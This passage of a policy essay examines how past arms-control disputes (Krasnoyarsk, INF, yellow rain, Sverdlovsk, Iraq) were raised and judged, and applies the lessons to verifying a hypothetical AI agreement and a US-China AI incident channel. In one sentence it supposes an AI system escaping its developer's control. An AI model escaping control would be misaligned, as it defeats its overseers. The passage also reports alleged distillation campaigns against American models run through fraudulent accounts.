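| Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, seen in 1973 | United States | The Soviets said they were launch-control centres; by early 1977 the Americans agreed |
| A Soviet missile-defence radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, installed in 1975 | United States | The Soviets confirmed that Kamchatka was a test range, where the treaty allowed such radars |
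| A net over a Soviet test silo, seen in 1977 | United States | The Soviets said the rule didn't apply, then removed the net |
| 177 retired American launchers | Soviet Union | The Americans supplied details of their condition; discussion stopped in mid-1975 |
| Dismantling of an American missile-defence site in Montana | Soviet Union | The Americans showed photographs from before and after |

The commission also wrote definitions. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most of the problems that the Americans raised in the treaty's early years involved activities that the treaty did not clearly allow or ban, and the two governments resolved them with agreed statements on questions such as what counted as "testing in ABM mode".

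But the commission could not set a limit that the negotiators had failed to agree on. During the SALT I talks, the Soviets refused to define a "heavy" missile. The Americans issued their own definition and said they expected the Soviets to respect it. The Soviets then built the SS-19, which counted as heavy under the American definition but violated nothing they had signed. The commission discussed the missile in 1975 and dropped the matter, and the SALT II negotiators later wrote a definition that both sides accepted.

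Graybeal knew of only one clear Soviet violation. By early 1976 the Soviets had to dismantle 51 old launchers to make way for new missiles on submarines, and they fell behind on 41 of them. They admitted it before the Americans could complain, and agreed that no more submarines carrying replacement missiles would begin sea trials until they had caught up. They had broken a timetable the commission wrote, not a limit in SALT I itself.

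Buchheim and Graybeal had a stake in this record, since both had run the American side of the commission and the Carter administration was trying to get SALT II through the Senate. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, was claiming in Reader's Digest that the Soviets had flagrantly violated their treaties. Graybeal thought Laird had exaggerated. On the SA-5 and the net, at least, the Americans could see that the activity had stopped, so they didn't have to rely on Soviet assurances.

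### Private or public

The commission's regulations kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal told the senators that the rule's negotiators had made clear that it didn't let either commissioner veto publication by the other's government, so Washington could still publish if it had to.

Buchheim thought privacy had contributed substantially to the commission's success. The delegations used the word "cheating" in their meetings, he said, but the Soviets "do not take well to it out in the street". Privacy also makes it easier to ask about something that may be innocent, because outsiders don't immediately conclude that the treaty is collapsing. And it lets a guilty party stop quietly. If the Americans had publicly called the SA-5 tests a violation, stopping them would have looked like a confession by Moscow.

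An accuser can also say more in private without exposing its sources. Graybeal knew of no case in which the need to protect intelligence had prevented the Americans from raising a question. But he warned that the Soviets might use the discussions to learn what American intelligence could detect.

But secrecy also protects a party that is merely stalling. Legislators, allies and the public can't tell whether the commission is resolving disputes or hiding them, and Buchheim admitted he had no complete answer for Americans who disliked the secrecy rule. In practice, the executive briefed congressional committees. Some details also leaked to the press before a special session on compliance in early 1975, and the Soviets resented the leaks.

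Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that during President Reagan's first term, public allegations of Soviet cheating made it harder for the commission to resolve them. That is plausible, but the allegations didn't stop the commission's technical work. In 1985, during a serious dispute, the two sides signed two "common understandings" at the end of a session, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'*.

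Graybeal advised keeping the discussion private and reconsidering publication once there was a result. An AI agreement would also need a deadline, because otherwise a party could avoid publicity by never reaching a result. For example, A and B could agree to keep a question private for three weeks. After that, either could announce that the question was still open, without publishing the evidence.

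### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The United States detected the inland radar at Krasnoyarsk in July 1983. General Richard Ellis, by then the American commissioner, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that it violated the ABM Treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviets answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The treaty allowed large radars anywhere for that purpose. The commission could not rule on who was right. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, complained that it was "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities", adding, "The problem is violations" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*).

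Soviet officials privately knew that the American complaint had merit. By December 1986 at least one had acknowledged in an internal note that the antenna faced inland, contrary to the treaty. The government continued to say publicly that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become the Soviet leader in 1985, proposed that an international staff operate the radar. This might have reassured the Americans about how the Soviets would use it, but its location would still have violated the treaty.

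A review of the ABM Treaty in Geneva ended in disagreement over the radar on 31 August 1988. In its closing statement, the US government (1988) said that it had been urging the Soviets for more than five years to correct the violation, in the commission and through other diplomatic channels. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the government also declared new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviets dismantled the radar.

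American diplomats looked for ways to make that easier. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, the State Department considered letting the Soviets reuse part of their investment, perhaps for a space facility on the same site, and issuing a joint statement about the ABM Treaty.

In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Shultz's successor, James Baker, that the radar was for early warning and that the Soviets had built it there for convenience and to save money (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation of ABM", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

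### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty had its own joint commission, the Special Verification Commission, which either side could convene. In 2013, the United States began raising suspicions about a new Russian cruise missile, and in July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of breaching the treaty. The commission did not meet about the matter until 15 November 2016, its first session in 13 years, according to Reif (2016), in *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*. Both sides brought complaints but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service. Another session in December 2017 didn't settle the dispute.

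Russia's main complaint was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles, but it also objected to American armed drones and target missiles. Washington denied all three charges. Even weak counter-charges can help an accused party. Graybeal thought that in the 1970s the Soviets had brought up the 177 retired American launchers partly to "keep the scorecard even". He advised against making the settlement of one complaint depend on another, since each side could then cite the other's refusal to justify its own.

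Outsiders had little evidence to judge by. The Moscow Times (2017) still called the public American claims "vague". Even the long test flights from a fixed launcher, which American officials described in 2018, were not clearly a breach, because the INF Treaty allowed countries to test sea-launched and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. The flights were a breach only if the missile was meant for a mobile launcher on land.

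The War Zone's *Russia shows off parts of its controversial cruise missile system* describes how Russia displayed a launcher and a missile canister, but not the missile itself, on 23 January 2019. Russian officers said the missile's range was just under 300 miles (480 kilometres), slightly less than an older model's, but nobody could check this by looking at the canister.

Brookings' *Russia denies it violates the INF Treaty* had suggested a better exhibition. The two governments would use the commission to agree on how Russia would show the missile to American technical experts, who could then work out its range. Measuring the fuel tank and engine might have settled the question, provided that Russia showed them a genuine missile. But by January 2019 this would not have satisfied the United States, which was demanding that Russia destroy the missile.

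Russia refused at talks in Geneva in the middle of the month (The Washington Times, 2019). Further talks in Beijing ended with "no progress", according to Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov (The Moscow Times, *Russia's Deputy Foreign Minister Says 'No Progress' on INF Talks*, 2019). The United States suspended the INF Treaty days later and left it in August.

### Why Moscow gave way only once

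The evidence against the radar was better than the evidence against the 9M729 missile. Shevardnadze compared the radar's size to the pyramids, and anyone with a good satellite could see where it stood and which way it faced. According to Arms Control Wonk, even prominent American supporters of arms control publicly criticised Moscow over it, including Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the ABM Treaty. A missile's range isn't visible from space, and the Americans kept much of their evidence on the 9M729 secret.

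But the evidence alone can't explain the Soviet admission. The radar was just as visible in 1983 as in 1989, and the Soviets denied the violation for six years. By 1989, they had more to gain from admitting it. Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, and the Americans had made the radar an obstacle to one. Construction had begun before he took office, so he could blame his predecessors. Giving up the radar was also a fairly small military loss, because it wasn't finished.

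To comply with the INF Treaty in 2019, Russia would have had to destroy a missile it had already deployed, and it had much less to gain. No larger agreement was on offer, and President Trump had announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. Washington still said Russia could save the treaty by returning to compliance, but Moscow had reason to doubt that.

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The American threat over Krasnoyarsk was also less absolute than it sounded, since Reagan had signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 while the radar was still standing. But the admission didn't come from a session of the joint commission in either dispute. A commission can show two governments that they have misunderstood each other, or define a term they have been using differently. If one government knows it is in breach and doesn't want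 to say so, the commission can only keep asking.

### Two consultations on biological weapons

Involving more states doesn't remove the problem if they too must all agree. Under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, the parties promise to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Any party can ask for a formal consultative meeting open to all of them, and this has happened twice.

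On 21 October 1996 an American anti-narcotics plane equipped for spraying crops flew over Cuba with permission. Some weeks later Cuba noticed an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that eats crops. In April 1997 it accused the United States of biological warfare. Washington said the pilot had released only smoke, to make his plane visible to a Cuban airliner. Unsatisfied, Cuba asked Russia, one of the three governments that administer the Biological Weapons Convention, to call a meeting, according to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022). The charge also raised the legal question of whether the Convention covers attacks with insects.

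The parties met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August, and a British ambassador, Ian Soutar, chaired the meeting. He said afterwards that the flight and the infestation were both clear, but that the meeting could not establish a causal link between them (news reports collected by the Federation of American Scientists). According to the United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), some states thought the meeting had left questions unresolved, while others thought holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult. On the second view, a state can comply with Article V without anyone learning what happened. Soutar kept consulting until December, then reported that the parties could not reach a definitive conclusion.

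Russia asked for the other meeting on 29 June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. It alleged that the United States was funding biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, a claim it had already taken to the UN Security Council three times (Quinn (2022), in *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*). Ukraine and the United States denied it. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, traces the charge to a Russian disinformation campaign about a decade old.

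The meeting began discussing the substance of Russia's claims on 5 September. Neither its chair nor the states attending could act as a judge. Aidan Liddle, the British ambassador who had chaired the preparatory meeting, gave a national statement rejecting the claims. According to CBW Events, the final report recorded that the parties had reached no consensus on the outcome.

In October Russia used another article of the Convention to ask the Security Council for an investigation. The Council voted on 2 November, with Russia and China in favour, the United States, Britain and France against, and the other ten members abstaining. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that members did not find Russia's evidence convincing. That may well be right, but the ten abstentions did not establish that the charge was false. The Trench's *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation*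 recounts that Russia then kept any mention of the two proceedings out of the final document of the Convention's review conference that year.

Cuba and Russia used the same procedure, Cuba to ask about a real infestation and Russia to defend an invasion. Any state can call a meeting on weak evidence with little risk to itself. An AI agreement could discourage this by requiring the accuser to say where and when the suspected breach happened and which rule it broke, so that the accused state can respond with relevant records rather than a general statement.

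### What an AI incident channel would need

The United States and China cannot yet use the incident channel they announced in September 2026 to raise suspicions with each other. The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

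Even for incidents, the planned US-China channel needs reporting rules first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government must require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, and thinks its survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

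To handle suspected breaches, the channel would also need a rule to apply, a right for each side to ask about the other's conduct, and a duty to answer. Under Bessent's plan, each side would warn the other about its own models, so in the invented case B would have no reason to warn A about its building, and A would have no right to ask for a warning.

Handling alerts and accusations together could discourage reporting. If B reports that one of its AI systems has escaped, and A treats the report as evidence of a breach, B may hesitate to report the next escape, even though A urgently needs to know about it. The same staff could handle both, but the agreement should say that an alert is not an admission of a breach, and that a party that reports promptly will face milder consequences.

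The channel would also have to work much faster than its predecessors, because B's suspected training run would take 42 days. The Standing Consultative Commission took from early 1975 to early 1977 to settle what the unfamiliar Soviet silos were for. In 2022, 68 days passed between Russia's request and the first day of substantive discussion. If A and B allowed three days for a private answer and a week each for a formal reply, a commission session and a visit, they would finish in 24 days.

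B could also switch off the chips during the talks, much as the Soviets agreed to hold back their submarines in 1976. If B were guilty, it would then no longer gain anything by dragging out the talks. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 24 days without 7,000 chips would cost about $8 million. An innocent government could afford that, and A could compensate it if the suspicion proved false.

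## When the accuser is also the judge

If the talks with B fail, A has to decide for itself whether B carried out a secret training run. There are good arguments for this arrangement between rival states, even though few people would trust a court where the prosecutor also gave the verdict.

### The case for self-judgement

The state that feels threatened often has the best evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that the United States has powerful technical capabilities and large analytical organisations to monitor its agreements, while many countries must rely on the bodies that implement the agreements. The accusing state's officials can look at an intercepted call, a satellite picture and an engineer's tip together, but an outside judge would see only what that state was willing to share.

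A can also act quickly, whereas a neutral judge might not rule until B had finished the model.

A also has more at stake than outside judges do. If B's secret model can break into A's military networks, a mistaken acquittal will hurt A and not the judges. But a mistaken conviction will hurt B, so this is a better argument for giving A a say in the verdict than for letting A decide alone.

The most persuasive argument for letting the accuser judge is that governments won't entrust their survival to outsiders. A government might refuse to sign an agreement that made it wait for someone else's verdict, or sign it and ignore the verdict in a crisis. Roberts (2001) argues that the major powers' special status in the United Nations increasingly depends on their capacity to enforce arms control treaties. If those powers must act against a violator, they will want to be convinced of the violation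 themselves.

Self-judgement also has a restraint, because B can judge A too. If A makes a baseless accusation, B may leave the agreement or invent a charge of its own. That risk should make A careful if A wants the agreement to last.

### How the United States reaches a verdict

The US government publishes its verdicts on other countries in an annual report. PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* summarises the law that requires it. The president must send the report to Congress by 15 April. The secretary of state writes it, needs the agreement of the head of the intelligence agencies, and must consult the defence and energy secretaries and the country's top military officer.

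The edition of April 2025, the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), mainly covers conduct in 2024. The department's arms control bureau led the work, using facts supplied by the intelligence agencies. It grades conduct as follows:

| Grade | Applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, or non-compliance | Binding agreements | The United States has determined that the state broke its obligation |
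| Compliance concern | Binding agreements | The state may have broken its obligation, but the facts or the law are too uncertain for a determination |
| Non-adherence | Political commitments | The United States has determined that the state did not keep its commitment |
| Adherence concern | Political commitments | The state may not have kept its commitment, but doubt remains |

North Korea, for example, was violating its duty to accept nuclear inspections. The department concluded that the available evidence did not support finding Burma in violation, though it remained worried by the country's lack of openness about past nuclear work.

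The grades usefully separate a suspicion from a verdict. But the department doesn't say how certain it must be to call a concern a violation, and it puts some of its findings in secret annexes. Outsiders may also struggle to tell why it examines one country and not another. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the 2018 edition assessed only Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the 2019 edition added several more countries. The additions could reflect new evidence or new priorities.

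The United States also judges itself in the report, and it found that it had met all its obligations in 2024. The department wrote that when other countries raised legitimate concerns, the government reviewed each matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance". A neutral reviewer would not set out to confirm compliance. The United States was withholding data that it owed Russia under New START, but the department did not consider this a violation. It called the withholding a lawful countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act meant to push another state back into compliance.

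Critics have attacked the report from opposite sides. Spring and Dodge (2012), in the Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report*, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted Congress to demand clearer answers. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, complained that the 2020 edition blamed other countries on little evidence while the Trump administration was abandoning arms control agreements. Both complaints may be fair, since a government can be vague about some cases and too sure of others.

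In July 2025 the State Department dissolved the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability, which was responsible for the report. Until 2023 the bureau's name had included "Verification and Compliance". A new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation now does this work. *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026) identifies Christopher Yeaw as its head in June 2026. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary who oversees it, told senators in March that the department had become leaner and more efficient. He was defending his own reorganisation, and efficiency is a poor measure of whether compliance analysts can still disagree with their superiors. The law still requires the annual report.

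### Yellow rain

In the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos said that aircraft had dropped a yellow substance on their villages and that people had fallen ill and died. On 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins (poisons made by fungi) (Tucker, 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*). If Haig was right, the Soviets had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

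At that point the physical evidence was one leaf and stem from Cambodia, on which an American university laboratory had found the toxins. In March 1982 Haig's department published a longer report that relied heavily on refugees' testimony. It attributed more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan to chemical and toxin attacks.

The US Army's laboratory then tested dozens of samples for the toxins and found none. Britain's chemical defence laboratory also found none, but British scientists did find pollen in the yellow spots. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues showed that bees had digested the pollen. They concluded that the spots were the droppings of wild Asian honeybees, which leave their nests in large numbers to defecate. In 1984 the team went to Thailand to observe the bees and was caught in a yellow shower.

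Between 1983 and 1985, a team of American officials based in Bangkok also went back to the refugees. They questioned witnesses more carefully than earlier interviewers had and could not confirm the attacks. The Reagan administration nevertheless included the charge in 1984 in its first report to Congress on Soviet non-compliance, and was still repeating it in 1987, according to *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987).

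The evidence that the yellow spots were bee droppings is strong. It doesn't prove that nobody attacked the Hmong, and some researchers who take the refugees' accounts seriously still want a new investigation. Soldiers may have used riot-control agents or some other chemical. But Haig had accused the Soviet Union of supplying a particular type of weapon, and when other laboratories tested the evidence for that weapon, they could not confirm it. The US government has never formally withdrawn the charge.

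### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg. Emigrants' accounts reached the West within months, and American analysts matched them with satellite pictures of unusual activity around a military laboratory in the city. In March 1980 the Carter administration asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviets replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, which is one way people can catch anthrax.

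This time Meselson, an independent scientist who was right about the bees, was too generous to the accused. He found the Soviet account plausible after Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988. (He looks back on his work on both cases in Future of Life Institute's *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain*.) In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted that military work had caused the outbreak.

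Meselson's team went to the city the next month to check. They asked families where each victim had been during the day on 2 April 1979 and mapped the answers. Nearly all the locations lay in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from the military laboratory. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day, and farm animals had died in villages further along the same line. Two Russian pathologists had also hidden tissue samples from the KGB, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores.

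The Americans had therefore been right about where the anthrax came from. The leak alone did not establish a breach of the Convention, which allows small quantities for defensive research, because the laboratory may have released less than a gram. Russia settled that question in 1992, when it admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme. The United States had been broadly right for 12 years without being able to prove it to anyone who doubted it.

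### Iraq

In the other two cases, the United States accused and protested. In Iraq it went to war.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, along with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The agencies relied partly on an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile biological laboratories. CIA officers did not interview him until 2004.

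The agencies disagreed about the nuclear evidence. The CIA thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's best centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The secret assessment recorded these objections, but the public version left out many of its qualifications and did not name the agencies that disagreed.

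UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but they did find that one type of missile could fly farther than the UN allowed. Iraq began destroying those missiles under their supervision.

On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He added that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the other inspectors, said they needed months to finish the remaining work. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later.

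The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors had not cleared Iraq before the war, and Blix had complained that the Iraqis couldn't account for weapons they once had. Iraq also would not have readmitted the inspectors so readily without the threat of invasion. But the inspectors' evidence was improving every week, and waiting a few more months would probably have exposed the mistake.

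The first argument for self-judgement, that the threatened state knows best, did not hold here. The United States had far more money and more satellites than the inspectors, but the inspectors could go into the buildings.

### What distorts a national verdict

A government's agencies can disagree about the evidence, and someone has to decide which to believe before the government can take a single position. Agencies disagreed about the aluminium tubes much as they had about Soviet nuclear tests, when an Air Force centre and a weapons laboratory interpreted similar data differently. A president who has already chosen a policy can usually find an agency whose analysis fits it.

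Domestic politics can also affect a verdict. When Haig made the yellow rain charge, the Reagan administration wanted Congress to pay for new chemical weapons, and a Soviet violation made the request easier to justify. This doesn't mean that officials invented the evidence, but they had little reason to look for an innocent explanation such as bee droppings. Withdrawing a charge is also embarrassing once a government has repeated it for years.

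A government may also accuse a rival of a breach, even correctly, as a pretext for leaving an agreement it already wants to leave. American officials had a strong case that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty, but some also disliked the treaty because it did not restrict China.

Governments sometimes keep quiet about a breach to protect their sources or a friend. On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa that resembled a nuclear explosion. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa, both parties to the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. President Carter wrote in his diary the following February that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. A White House panel of scientists concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear, and Washington accused nobody. The evidence was uncertain enough to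 justify silence, but accusing Israel would also have been very awkward.

Other countries know about these motives and discount accusations accordingly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a third country thinks there is a 5% chance that B is guilty and expects A to accuse a guilty B 90% of the time. If it thinks A would accuse an innocent B only 5% of the time, A's accusation raises the chance of guilt to 49%. If it suspects that A wants to leave the agreement and would accuse an innocent B half the time, the accusation raises the chance to only 9%. A may have the same evidence in both cases, so it has a selfish reason to make its own verdicts harder to manipulate.

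### Clauses that let a state judge for itself

Some treaties contain self-judging clauses, which explicitly let a party decide whether an exception applies to it. Arms control treaties often have one that lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. That party makes the decision, even if the others think its reason is absurd.

Governments have argued most about the security exception in world trade law. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". They disagree about how much of this the country may judge for itself. If it may judge everything, it can break almost any trade rule by citing security.

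In 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia replied that the restrictions protected its security and that the panel hearing the case had no power to examine that claim.

In its April 2019 report, *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, the panel rejected Russia's argument about the panel's powers. It held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, because that is a matter of fact. Russia could define its own essential security interests, but had to do so in good faith, and the restrictions had to have some plausible connection with the emergency. The panel ruled in Russia's favour because it found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 clearly counted as an emergency and that the restrictions were not too remote from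 it.

The United States, a third party to the case, objected to any such review. It argued that the words "which it considers" covered the whole exception, so the panel could only record that Russia had invoked it. The objection reflects a serious concern that trade specialists may have no experience of military threats and that a government may be unable to show them its secret evidence.

Still, the panel required very little, and a state facing a real emergency should be able to meet its test. In December 2022 other panels applied similar reasoning to American tariffs on steel and aluminium and found no emergency that would justify them. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because Washington had blocked their appointment, so the rulings never took effect.

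Small differences in a treaty's wording can determine who judges. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice examined a treaty with an exception for measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. Because the exception did not contain the words "it considers", the court decided for itself whether the American measures were necessary, and found that they were not.

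An AI agreement could borrow the 2019 panel's approach and let A suspend its duties only on the basis of a fact that others can check, such as a large cluster missing from B's register. A would still decide how dangerous the cluster was. If A could suspend its duties whenever it "considers" that B is cheating, it would have promised hardly anything.

### A charge with no treaty behind it

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American AI models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused them of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually more capable, model. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that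 the agencies listed the models each company had targeted and described how each had hidden its requests, for example behind fraudulent accounts and resellers.

In February OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks, and Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude models across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. The White House made a broader accusation in April (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The American companies have the records of these exchanges, but they also compete with the companies they accuse.

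China denied the charge the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance (AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a normal technique, and claimed that American firms had used it on Chinese models.

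Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the foreign ministry did not address any of the allegations about particular companies. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the Americans had provided no evidence. Both criticisms have some force, since a general denial doesn't answer detailed allegations, and the allegations aren't themselves evidence that outsiders can test. Moonshot was more specific, attributing its Kimi K3 model's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

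In an independent check, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese researchers openly describe training models on the output of American models, as reported in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 paper, a Shanghai team selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to help train one of Alibaba's. These findings support the claim that distillation is common in China, but they do not establish that the six companies ran the covert campaigns described in the advisory.

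Even if the advisory is entirely accurate, it is unclear what rule China has broken. Distillation is not illegal, according to the same Reuters report. The agencies complained that the companies had violated "U.S. AI companies’ terms of use" (Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Those terms are private contracts, and the Chinese government never agreed to them. China's commerce ministry considers some of them unfair, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*.

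The agencies cautiously wrote that the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls well short of the control that would make the copying an act of China. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that Beijing tacitly encourages but doesn't direct.

The two governments have not agreed on who should judge the dispute. When American officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the Chinese said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to an American official quoted by Reuters. They made no concrete commitments, and the two sides did not settle who would decide what counts as theft. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told The Straits Times that later rounds of the AI dialogue could take up distillation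 once the two sides trust each other more.

Each side is acting on its own verdict. Treasury Secretary Bessent has threatened sanctions, and China has promised countermeasures if the United States acts against its companies. American developers have made distillation harder, which is one reason Z.AI's next flagship model is late, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that a separate American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad could delay such models further.

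### Making a national verdict more reliable

A state can keep the right to judge and still make its verdicts harder to distort. It could start by separating the analysts who estimate whether a breach happened from the officials who decide how to respond. The analysts would write down their estimate before ministers discussed a response, and ministers could reject it but not edit it. A separate office isn't enough by itself. The United States had an independent arms control agency until 1999, yet one of its directors treated uncertainty about Soviet nuclear tests as a sign of guilt.

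The state should also publish its standard of proof. American intelligence agencies have a public scale for their reports, in which "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80% and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. If the advisory on distillation used that scale, it left up to a 45% chance that the Chinese government did not know. The annual compliance report could use the same numbers, for instance by reserving the word "violation" for a chance above 90%. Analysts can't measure such chances precisely, but a published figure would let others see when a government had lowered its standard.

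The people who rely on the verdict need to hear the dissent. In 2002 the secret assessment included objections about the aluminium tubes, but most of the public could not learn which agencies had made them. A could publish a short statement from any agency that disagreed, with the secret details removed. If the Energy Department's view of the tubes had been published under its name, journalists and foreign governments would have known that the centrifuge experts doubted the claim.

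Outsiders can test some evidence without seeing all of it. The Meselson Archive's *Yellow Rain* recommends avoiding leading questions to witnesses, confirming chemical results in an independent laboratory and exposing theories to wide criticism. *Epidemic field investigation* proposes that investigators of an alleged biological or chemical attack follow much the same well-tested steps that doctors use for any outbreak. Mapping the victims in Sverdlovsk was standard work of this kind.

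A could similarly give scientists in several countries the heat and electricity readings from B's building, mixed with readings from cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres, without revealing which were which. If the scientists couldn't pick out the suspicious building, A should doubt its own analysts. The American companies could also remove customers' names from a sample of the exchanges they attribute to Chinese developers and let outside researchers examine it.

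Allies can usefully check an accusation only if they have their own evidence. Several of America's allies also believed in 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons, but they often relied on the same defectors as the United States. Britain's laboratory helped more with yellow rain because it ran its own tests. Scientists can also be mistaken, as Meselson's first opinion of Sverdlovsk shows, and they may need access that only the accused state can give.

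Finally, a verdict should have a review date. The yellow rain charge was still in the 1987 American report, two years after the team in Bangkok had stopped looking for attacks it could not confirm. A could promise to reconsider its verdict on B every six months, and immediately if B opened the building.

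## Outside inspectors and outside verdicts

Other governments may suspect that A reached the verdict it wanted on B, however careful A was. An outside organisation could do some of the inspecting and judging instead. Three international organisations already do this for nuclear and chemical weapons, and they differ in how much of the judging they leave to governments.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) supplies data, and each state decides what the data mean. The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of governments, which votes on whether a country has complied. The OPCW also has inspectors and a political council, and since 2018 it has had a team that names those responsible for some chemical attacks.

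### Data without a verdict

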